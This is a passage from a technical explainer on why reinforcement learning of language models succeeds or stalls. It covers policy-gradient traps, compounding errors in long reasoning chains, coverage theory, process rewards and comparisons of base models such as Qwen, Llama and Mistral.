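Mei and Osband ran simulations with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, reducing Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time of ordinary policy gradient grew faster than 1/Δ, while that of the gated method grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ. They also took a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits and trained it for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image. They then gave it 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Longer mistraining led to a higher final error with ordinary policy gradient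 but hardly affected the final error with the gate.

Their own counterexample shows what can go wrong when situations share parameters. A policy faces one of two situations with equal probability and can act or do nothing. Acting earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and doing nothing earns 0. A single parameter sets the probability p of acting in both, so the average reward is −45p and the best choice is never to act. Ordinary policy gradient changes the parameter at a rate of −45p(1 − p), which drives p to zero. With all negative advantages removed, the rate becomes

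5p(1 − p)(1 − 11p)

and p settles at 1/11, for an average reward of about −4. The gate discards the rare, very costly failures that would have taught the policy not to act. Mei and Osband present this as a limit of their theorems and not as evidence that the method fails in most networks. It is still relevant to language models, which use the same parameters for every prompt.

### Do language models choose between strategies like this?

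Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for something like these options in real models. They sorted a model's responses into reasoning patterns before and after reinforcement learning, and measured each pattern's success rate by having the models continue partial responses that followed it. On an easy version of Countdown with only addition and subtraction, the base model relied mainly on three patterns. Training moved it mostly to the most successful one, while each pattern's success rate hardly changed. This supports treating patterns as options with fixed rewards, though the sorting for Countdown depended on another language model's judgement.

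With fixed success rates, the mathematics is the same as in the three-option example. Chen, Li and Zou prove that training finds the best pattern quickly if the base model's overall accuracy is already higher than the success rate of every other pattern, so that all the others have negative advantages. If the second-best pattern's success rate is higher than the overall accuracy, training can go through what they call an entanglement stage, in which that pattern holds back the best one.

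They also derive a limit on how long this stage lasts. It grows faster than exponentially with the ratio

(1 − π(second-best)) / π(best)

This upper limit allows for a very long delay but doesn't prove that one occurs. The favourable start in the three-option example shows how loose the limit may be. The second-best option also beats the average reward there, and the ratio is about 20, yet the policy needs only about 100 updates.

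Their experiments on long arithmetic expressions showed both kinds of behaviour. They fine-tuned the starting models on different mixtures of solutions, which changed how often each model used each pattern. Depending on the mixture, reinforcement learning either found the best pattern quickly or struggled for a while before moving to it, so the worse pattern at most delayed training in these runs.

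### When a correct step lowers the chance of success

So far each strategy has been a single choice with a fixed success rate. A chain of reasoning is a series of choices, and a correct step may be useless if the model usually gets the next one wrong. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model that already knows a set of operations and has to learn which one to apply at each step. It gets only an outcome reward. For a given step and operation, they define the task-advantage ratio as

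ρ = P(success | the model picks this operation) / P(success | it picks any other)

Training uses only successful chains, and the expected change in the operation's score is proportional to

P(picked | success) · (1 − P(picked)) · (1 − 1/ρ)

The first two factors are never negative, so the operation becomes more likely if the ratio ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1, whether or not the operation belongs to the correct solution.

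In the paper's two-step example, the prompt is the digit 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt was 1, and it rejects mixed pairs. Writing 1 is therefore the correct operation at both steps, and the base model picks it with probability p0 each time.

Each step is correct with probability p0. If the first digit is correct, the chain succeeds when the second is correct, which has probability p0. If the first digit is wrong, the chain succeeds when the second is also wrong and the prompt was 1, which has probability (1 − p0)/2. These two probabilities are equal at p0 = 1/3. The success rate of the whole chain is p0² + (1 − p0)²/2.

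| p0 per step | Success after a correct first step | Success after a wrong first step | Overall success at the start | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 45% | 41.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 35% | 33.5% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 30% | 34.0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% | 44.0% | 100% |

Below the threshold, the correct step makes success less likely, so training removes it. This increases the wrong step's advantage, and the model ends up always writing 2, 2. Above the threshold, the same feedback favors the correct step. Barzilai and colleagues prove this for infinitely large batches, and their simulations with batches of 256 gave the same result.

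At first, a model that starts at p0 = 0.1 succeeds more often than one that starts at 0.4, but its final success rate is half as high. The overall success rate is lowest at p0 = 1/3 and rises on both sides. Training moves the model up the slope from wherever it starts, so a model that starts below 1/3 reaches only 50 percent. An ordinary policy gradient would follow the same slope, so the problem doesn't come from using only successful chains. Larger groups would only make the estimate of that slope more accurate.

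### When partly correct chains help

Sometimes a correct step gives an advantage that is too small to use. Barzilai and colleagues illustrate this with hidden parity, a puzzle on a list of d values, each 1 or −1. The answer is the product of a secret subset of them. For each value in turn, the model either multiplies it into a running product or skips it. Suppose the model starts by choosing at random.

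A correct choice at one position matters only if all the other d − 1 choices are also correct, which has probability 1/2^(d−1). Otherwise the product is right half the time by chance. The chance of success is therefore

½ · (1 + 1/2^(d−1))

after a correct choice and ½ after a wrong one, so the task-advantage ratio is 1 + 1/2^(d−1). The advantage is 25 percent for three values but only 0.2 percent for ten. With ten values, a correct choice raises the success rate from 50 to about 50.1 percent. It would take about half a million attempts with each choice for that difference to equal the typical sampling error.

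About half of all attempts succeed here at first, so most groups contain both successes and failures, and GRPO would keep updating the model. But those updates would be almost entirely noise, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct calculation.

The prospects for training are much better when partly correct chains are more likely to succeed than completely wrong ones. In another of the paper's examples, each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by a factor λ between 0 and 1, which represents the chance of recovering from the mistake. The task-advantage ratio of the correct operation is then 1/λ, however long the chain is. If a mistake halves the chance of success, the ratio is 2 whether the chain has five steps or fifty.

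Barzilai and colleagues prove that when the correct operation has an advantage at every step throughout training, the number of updates needed grows only about as fast as the square of the chain's length. This count excludes failed attempts, because their procedure keeps sampling until it has enough successes. They argue that language models solving reasoning problems resemble this case more than hidden parity, since a model can often reach the right answer despite some mistakes. That is plausible for many mathematics problems, but they leave measuring the ratio in a language model as an open question.

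### Slow escape or no escape

The policy eventually escapes the three-option trap but never escapes the two-step trap. The difference comes from how freely the policy can change one choice without changing others. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* shows that exact gradients eventually lead to the best option for tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable score for every action in every situation. The best option's probability may fall for a long time, but it never reaches zero, and after some point it can only rise. This guarantee sets no useful limit on how long that takes, so it is compatible with the exponential waits that Li and colleagues found.

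The guarantee can fail when options share parameters. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies policies that calculate each option's score as a weighted sum of fixed features, so changing one weight changes several scores. It gives an example with three options in which policy gradient never converges to the best one from certain starting points, whatever the constant learning rate. The best option starts out very unlikely, as in the tabular trap.

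The model of Barzilai and colleagues is also linear in fixed features. Its probability of choosing an operation depends on the position in the chain but not on the prompt or on what the model has written so far. In the two-step example, this restriction forces the model to use the same probabilities for its second digit whether the first was 1 or 2. A tabular policy could learn separately that a 1 should follow a 1. The correct first step would then become more valuable, and the policy would eventually escape, possibly after a long delay. The permanent 50 percent therefore depends on this restriction, but the tiny advantage in hidden parity does not, because it follows from counting which random choices succeed.

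A language model fits neither description exactly. Unlike the restricted model, it can take its earlier tokens into account, but it has no separate score for every possible piece of text, so the tabular guarantee does not cover it. In a run of a few hundred steps, a permanent trap would look the same as a very slow escape.

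## Why do long chains of reasoning make a strategy so much harder to reach?

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, all of them have to be right, and the model's success at one step doesn't depend on the others. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the solution in 12 percent of attempts. A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time completes it about once in 27,000 attempts. The first model is one and a half times as likely to get a single step right, but about 3,300 times as likely to earn an outcome reward.

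If s is the success rate per step and H the number of steps, the initial success rate is

p0 = sᴴ

With groups of 16 rollouts, 87 percent of the first model's groups contain both successes and failures, compared with about one in 1,700 of the second model's. Learning time scales roughly as 1/p0, so it grows exponentially with chain length, and beyond a certain length the gradient is practically zero.

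| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 50 steps | Longest chain with at least a 1-in-1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 124 billion | 13 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | 65 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 687 steps |

In one experiment on real language models, a fairly small difference in the starting chance of each word separated a run that barely improved from one that succeeded. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing one exact 14-word film quotation. Qwen2-1.5B began with a 0.31 percent chance of producing it and reached only 0.71 percent. After some supervised fine-tuning on the quotation, the same model began at 8 percent and reached 92.5 percent. Spread evenly over the 14 words, the two starting chances are about 66 and 83 percent per word.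 The larger Qwen2-7B began at 3.5 percent and reached 99.9 percent, after a plateau of about 40 steps.

### When the steps are not independent

The formula assumes that the success rate per step is constant and that the model never recovers from a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the formula from these assumptions, then shows that real models violate the first. In its experiment, models received a list of words, each with a number, and had to keep a running total as they were given one word per turn. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would have kept that chance above 50 percent for 68 turns.

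When the researchers planted errors in earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, but base models usually have not had that training.

Self-correction has the opposite effect. If a model repairs a mistake with probability c and then continues normally, its effective success rate per step is s + (1 − s)c. With s = 0.6 and c = 0.4, this rate is 0.76, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 240. With c = 0.8, that chance is 19 percent. The repair probability c plays the same role as λ in the example from Barzilai and colleagues.

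Models that have already learned to reason can have a high c. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which errors were planted in solutions to grade-school problems. DeepSeek-R1 models of various sizes reached the right answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases even though the error stayed in their written reasoning. Qwen3-4B more often backtracked openly, and recovered this way in 82 percent of cases on harder competition problems.

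Models without this training recover less reliably. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every model it tested, but planted errors lowered the accuracy of every model except R1. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters corrected fewer than 40 percent of errors even when the researchers pointed them out. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recover two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models on some step-by-step tasks, though less often on one logic test. So a weak base model probably benefits less from self-correction than the figures for finished reasoning models suggest.

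*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk of error, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. If so, a 1,000-token response with ten key tokens behaves like a chain of ten steps rather than 1,000. A model that gets each of those ten right 80 percent of the time succeeds in about 11 percent of attempts.

The relevant s is the chance that the model takes the right step unprompted in the middle of a solution, which can be much lower than its accuracy when asked for that step alone. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested three small language models on artificial tasks that combine several simple operations. Some checkpoints performed every operation reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations made complete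 solutions appear occasionally, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

### The coverage coefficient

Theorists describe the gap between the base model and a good policy with the coverage coefficient. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define it as

C = max π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the base model, π\* is the best policy and the maximum is over all prompts and responses. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

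The best policy here maximises the average reward minus a penalty of β times its divergence from the base model. Many training setups include such a penalty to keep the model's language from degrading. The best policy's probability for each response is the base model's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards between 0 and Rmax, the coverage coefficient is therefore at most exp(Rmax/β).

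In the 20-step problem at 60 percent per step, suppose a correct response earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.05, the best policy almost always answers correctly, and the coefficient is about 27,000. With β = 0.2, the coefficient is only 148, but the penalty is so strong that even the best policy answers correctly just 0.5 percent of the time. A low coefficient can therefore mean either that the base model is good or that the penalty prevents much improvement.

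Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework needs a number of samples at least of the order of

min{C, exp(Rmax/β)}

to come close to the best policy in the worst case. An algorithm in this framework can learn about a response only by sampling it, either from the base model or from another policy of the same family. The full theorem also requires the policies to have enough adjustable parameters. It exempts algorithms that score at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text.

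In the proof, the algorithm must find one high-reward response that the base model rarely produces. It can draw from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C draws, or it can try other parameter settings to find one that makes the response likely. Only settings very close to the right one make it likely, and the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

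### Why clever exploration saves scores but not samples

Algorithms that seek out informative responses can learn with far fewer rewards. Foster and colleagues study a model in which d fixed features describe each response and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. A well-chosen set of scored responses is enough to estimate the weights, and the size of that set depends on d rather than on the coverage coefficient.

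The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the base model but obtains scores only for pairs that differ in ways not represented among those already scored. It then uses the estimated reward to select among further draws from the base model. The number of scores no longer depends on coverage, but the number of draws still does, because the base model must produce a good response before the algorithm can select it, even once the features of a good response are known.

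This saving is useful when a person or a slow proof checker has to score each response. Checking a response to a Countdown puzzle takes almost no compute, so most of the compute goes to generating responses, and training a model with poor coverage takes as much as before.

Foster and colleagues also show that an algorithm can need much less computation if it explores one step at a time. The amount then depends on the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities at any single token. This ratio can be 2 while the ratio for a whole response of H tokens is 2ᴴ, or about a million for 20 tokens. The algorithm must be able to return to partial responses and continue them differently. It also needs known features that describe the value of every partial response, which is a strong assumption.

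### What policy gradient can learn from outcome rewards

Foster and colleagues' bound applies to all algorithms in their framework, but we can't tell from it how well ordinary policy gradient does. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) work this out for a simplified language model in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Its features are fixed, training changes only the weights on them, and every prompt has exactly one correct response. They also assume that some choice of weights gives each correct next token a higher score than every alternative, by a margin of at least γ.

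If the base model gives the correct response a likelihood of α, a variant of policy gradient can raise that likelihood to 1 − ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. The term 1/α is the cost of finding the correct response, and 1/ε is the cost of making it reliable. With γ = 0.1 and a target of 99 percent, a base model with 90 percent accuracy per step needs about 11,000 queries on the 20-step problem, and one with 60 percent needs about 2.7 million.

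The two query counts add rather than multiply because the method tries the current policy first on each prompt, and draws from an even mixture of the base model and random guessing only if that fails. It keeps drawing until it finds the correct response or reaches a limit. A simpler version that draws once per prompt from the mixture needs about 1/(αεγ²) queries, or about 270 million for the weaker model.

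With k possible tokens at each of N positions, random guessing finds the correct response with probability 1/kᴺ. When α is not significantly higher than this, learning the response can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu say that such a response is outside the base model's support.

Researchers tested this on an artificial task with 32 possible tokens, 128 positions, and prompts in 32 clusters. For four clusters, the base model's likelihood of the correct response was below one in a trillion. None of the four improved in 4,000 steps of training with outcome rewards, while clusters with a higher initial likelihood did improve.

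### The likelihood quantile

A base model usually covers some prompts well and others hardly at all, so a single α cannot describe it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore set aside the share ε of prompts with the lowest likelihoods and define the likelihood quantile Q(ε) as the lowest likelihood among the rest.

Suppose the base model gives the correct response a likelihood of at least 1 percent on 95 percent of prompts and is no better than chance on the others. Then Q(0.10) is at least 0.01, and reducing the average error to 10 percent takes on the order of 100/γ² queries. But Q(0.04) is 1/kᴺ, so reducing it to 4 percent can take a number of queries exponential in N. The average success rate climbs and then stalls near 95 percent, because progress on the remaining prompts is too slow to see.

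A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm that uses only outcome rewards and samples from the base model can do much better. Better pre-training does not necessarily help either. For the hardest problems that fit the assumptions, a base model trained on too few solved examples has a likelihood quantile no better than chance, whatever the training method. With somewhat more examples, supervised training alone reaches the target error.

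Real training often goes far better than this worst case. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, for example, the model improved greatly on grade-school problems. The base model was neither close to perfect nor close to chance on many of those problems, and reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot in that middle range.

### Rewarding each step

A process reward can keep the number of attempts from growing exponentially with the chain's length, because the model no longer has to get the entire chain right before it learns anything. Suppose a checker can confirm each step, and the model can retry a step until it succeeds. If each try has a 60 percent chance of success, a step takes 1.67 tries on average, and all 20 steps take about 33, compared with about 27,000 attempts at the full chain.

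Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a version of this for their model. They replace the likelihood quantile with a token-level version, based on the least likely correct token in each response, given that all earlier tokens are correct. In the worst case, the search term in the number of reward queries falls from kᴺ/γ² to Nk/γ². With k = 32 tokens and N = 128 positions, kᴺ is about 10¹⁹² and Nk is 4,096. In their artificial task, process rewards also raised the average likelihood on the four clusters where outcome rewards had left it unchanged.

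However, this checker is extremely informative because it can compare every token with the only correct solution. Nobody has such a checker for an unsolved problem.

Clay and colleagues tried a less exact approach with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem. Outcome rewards raised its success rate from 4 to 10 percent. When a language model judge also gave credit for five intermediate results, the rate reached 92 percent. The researchers designed the rewards around this problem and also measured success on it, so the experiment shows that partial credit can guide a search, but not that the model learned a general skill. After the researchers had trained the model to avoid the correct answer, partial credit raised its average reward, but the model never reached a correct final answer.

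A small process reward may prevent some failures. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that training only on outcomes made models worse at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts. Giving the process reward a weight of 20 percent restored their performance.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that outcome scores can be nearly as informative as step-by-step scores, which seems to contradict the case for process rewards. Given many complete attempts and their total scores, one can fit a reward for each step so that the rewards in each attempt add up to its total. The extra data this requires grows only polynomially with the length of the chain, provided the attempts cover every situation a good policy would encounter and every action it would take.

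That condition is much harder to meet for a language model than for a maze. In a maze, many routes lead through the same junction, so the data can cover every junction without containing the best route. A language model's situation is the entire text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce, so data that covers the last step of a solution must contain the whole solution. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu add that even when the reward has been learned perfectly, finding a response that earns it remains a problem.

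### How pre-training creates coverage

If coverage shrank exponentially with length in every case, it would be hard to explain why reinforcement learning works on long solutions at all. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer part of the explanation. They define the coverage profile as

Cov(N) = P[π_data(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N]

which is the share of responses in the training data's distribution that the model makes at least N times too unlikely. A low value is good. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for success when one samples about N responses and keeps the best. They think that reinforcement learning needs some form of coverage too, but they leave the minimum requirement open.

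Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage with little or no dependence on response length. Estimates based on cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pre-training, are too pessimistic. The model's average error, added up over a whole response, grows with length, and under a simple bound based on this total, the required number of samples grows exponentially.

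Because the loss is logarithmic, a model that makes a training response N times too unlikely adds log N to its loss on that example. If it did this to a large share of the examples, it could not make up the loss on the others, and training would select a different model. This argument counts poorly covered responses regardless of their length.

A model can also have good coverage on average and still miss a rare strategy. Suppose one kind of solution appears in one of every 10,000 texts, and a model that simply counts frequencies trains on 5,000 texts. There is a 61 percent chance that none of those texts contains this kind of solution, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. The model's cross-entropy is then infinite, but its coverage profile is still excellent, because it misses only 0.01 percent of the distribution. Good average coverage doesn't help if reinforcement learning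 needs the missing solution. The rare switch from key to hammer in the chest game is an example.

The theorem also assumes that the training data contains good responses to the prompts that come up later, and that the model can represent the data's distribution. Chen and colleagues show that under plain stochastic gradient descent, a common training method, coverage can still get worse as length increases, though rescaling the gradients fixes this in their model.

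### Real models have many right answers and changing features

Most reasoning problems have many correct responses, so the theory is too pessimistic if its assumption of a single correct response is taken literally. A model that predicts each token of a particular 500-token solution with 95 percent probability would reproduce that solution less than once in 100 billion attempts. It may still solve the problem often, because a vast number of other wordings lead to the same answer. The relevant α is the total probability of all the responses that the checker accepts. Chen and colleagues call the corresponding measure answer-level coverage and note that it can be much better than coverage of complete responses. But answer-level coverage also includes lucky guesses, which can account for nearly all the successes in a puzzle like hidden parity.

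A less obvious limitation is that the linear model's features are fixed. Reinforcement learning normally changes many layers of a real model, so practice on one problem can alter how the model represents another and make a previously unlikely solution easier to reach. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning often changes the features very little, in which case a linear model would be a fair approximation. That approximation is less convincing for long runs that change a model's behaviour substantially.

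Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared their theory with two real models by sampling 64 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. The finished Qwen3-8B had a higher likelihood quantile than its base model over most of the range, but both models' quantiles dropped to zero for the hardest problems. This result is consistent with the predicted barrier, but it is weak evidence for it, because 64 samples cannot distinguish a small success rate from a negligible one, and the theory predicts very different training times for the two.

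## How much does the starting model matter in real training runs?

If learning time depends heavily on the initial success rate, the same training should give very different results on different base models. Several research groups have found that it does. Their experiments also show that a base model can be "better" in different ways. It may answer more problems correctly from the start, it may tend to check its work and try again, or it may simply have seen the test problems during pre-training.

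### Initial accuracy

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering ten open models from four families. The researchers trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, sampling eight rollouts per problem and rewarding only correct answers. They used the same training settings for all models, though they gave weaker models simpler prompts and chose problems of suitable difficulty. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

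| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
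| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |

Among the ten models, those that started higher also finished higher, with a correlation of 0.97 between starting and final scores. The starting score was a poor guide to the gain, though, with a correlation of only 0.35, which could easily be chance with so few models. DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B started within a point of each other, but DeepSeek-Math-7B gained twice as much.

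Every model improved, even Mistral-7B, but about two thirds of Mistral-7B's gain came from the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where its score rose from 21 to 75 percent. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from MATH, its score rose only from 4 to 16 percent. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on the harder MATH problems alone, it seldom earned a reward, and its responses grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, did best when it trained on the hardest set. A strict format rule could also make training fail. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers gave a reward of −1 to any response that didn't put its answer in the required box, because this penalised many correct solutions.

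Initial accuracy is also hard to measure. Zeng and colleagues measured Qwen-2.5-1.5B at 29.6 percent on MATH-500 before training and 59.0 percent after it. For a Qwen model of the same size, *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.8 percent before and 57.4 percent after, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 and 57.2 percent. The final scores differ by less than two points, but the gain is about 29 points in the first study and about 54 in the other two.

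The low starting scores most likely come from the prompt or the expected answer format. The model that scored 3.8 percent in Roy and colleagues' test also solved 55 percent of GSM8K, so it could do some mathematics. Their 0.5-billion-parameter model started higher on MATH-500, at 23.4 percent, but reached only 33.8 percent after the same training. A low score can come from a problem that reinforcement learning fixes within a few steps, and choosing between these two models by starting score would have meant picking the wrong one.

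### Checking and backtracking

Two models with similar initial accuracy can also improve by very different amounts. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the first section. Both models started with similarly low scores and trained for 250 steps of Proximal Policy Optimization with four rollouts per prompt. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60 percent, while Llama finished at about 30 percent.

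The researchers suspected that the difference came from how the two models worked on a problem. They used another language model to look for four behaviours in the responses: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach (backtracking), setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen did all four far more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, did most of them more often than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked.

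Backtracking helps in Countdown because it lets the model try many expressions in one response. Suppose each expression has a 2 percent chance of hitting the target. A response that tries 20 expressions and recognises the right one succeeds 33 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a response that stops after one. A model that sometimes backtracks like this gives reinforcement learning a much better behaviour to reward, even if its average accuracy is still low.

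To find out whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small number of Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions and was prompted to show the behaviours in them. After this priming, Llama matched Qwen. It did equally well when all the solutions were wrong but showed the right behaviours, so it wasn't learning the answers. When the examples were the same length but filled with placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 percent, so longer responses alone didn't help.

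Priming on Countdown solutions might teach only Countdown, so the researchers also tried continued pre-training on general mathematical text. They selected one set of web documents that showed the four behaviours and another that showed hardly any of them, then had a Qwen model rewrite both in the same question-and-answer format. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen after training on the first set but improved little after training on the second. This is good evidence that the behaviours matter, at least for Countdown, a puzzle that suits trial and error unusually well.

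Other models have acquired such behaviours during training. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, almost none of Mistral-Small-24B's responses to olympiad problems included checking or backtracking at the start of training, but about half did by the end. The behaviours may have been present but rare at the start. If they appeared in one response in a thousand, a single pass through 8,000 problems with eight rollouts each would produce about 64 examples. Mistral-7B never picked up these behaviours, and many of its longer responses were gibberish in a mixture of languages.

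In the same study, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. This raised its initial accuracy but lowered the peak accuracy it later reached, and 500 steps of fine-tuning lowered the peak more than 100 steps did. The fine-tuned models also less often checked their work or tried alternatives, presumably because they had learned to imitate solutions that go straight to the answer.

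### Does the model have to be large?

The Chinese company DeepSeek concluded from its early failures that model size matters a great deal. Its technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes trials with a 7-billion-parameter model and with a 16-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. As their responses grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Reinforcement learning produced large gains only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

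DeepSeek also compared two ways of training the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. After imitating 800,000 responses prepared with DeepSeek-R1, it scored 72.6 percent. The comparison is uneven because the second method benefited from the reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek-R1. But both runs started from the same model, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the 25.6-point gap. The model was large enough to learn better strategies than its own reinforcement learning run found.

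DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model did find successful strategies through reinforcement learning alone. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it scored 71.0 percent, nearly the same as the 32-billion-parameter model that learned by imitation. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent after imitating DeepSeek-R1. So a model may need to be larger to discover a strategy than to carry it out.

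Later runs cast doubt on any fixed minimum size. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 updates and reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. It chose this model because it was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its pre-training data could not have included a reasoning model's responses. The survey also lists Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, which reached 56.4 percent through reinforcement learning from its base model, 9 points more than the Qwen model with over four times as many parameters. This result shows that 7 billion parameters can be enough, but not that MiMo was the better starting point, because the two runs differed in their data and methods.

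### What the model met in pre-training

Outsiders rarely know what data a public model was pre-trained on, so it is hard to say why one model trains better than another. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pre-training their own models from scratch. The models had only 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every step were right.

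In one experiment, the base model stayed the same and only the problems used for reinforcement learning changed. In pre-training, the model had seen problems that take two to ten arithmetic operations, and it could solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on these problems made it more reliable but did not raise its pass@128, the share of problems it solves within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve only occasionally, raised its pass@128 on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training directly on the hardest problems, with 17 to 20 operations, did not produce comparable gains.

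Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's edge of competence. For Mistral-7B, the harder MATH problems probably lay beyond it.

A second experiment varied the pre-training. The researchers wrote the same kinds of problem in two settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. During pre-training, each model saw problems of every length in the first setting, but only the simplest, with two operations, in the second. The researchers varied how common these two-operation problems were. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning, with half the problems from each setting.

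When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skill over to it. At 1 percent, the trained model could solve problems in the second setting with as many as 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model needed some exposure to the basic pieces of that setting, but not to long problems in it. Similarly, in the first section's chest game, the switch from key to hammer had to be common enough in the training games. The threshold for these tiny models lies between 0.1 and 1 percent, and we have little reason to expect the same figure for larger ones.

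Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in pre-training also explain why Qwen models respond better to reinforcement learning than Llama models do. They point in particular to mid-training, a late stage of pre-training on material closer to the reasoning tasks that follow.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also learn its training problems perfectly and still gain little from them. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. For each model, they sampled 16 responses to every problem, kept only problems with at least one correct and one incorrect response, and balanced these across difficulty levels. The training problems were therefore about equally hard for each model, which largely rules out initial accuracy as the explanation for differences in their results. In one set of runs,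 each model trained on only eight mathematics problems.

| Base model | Steps until training reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

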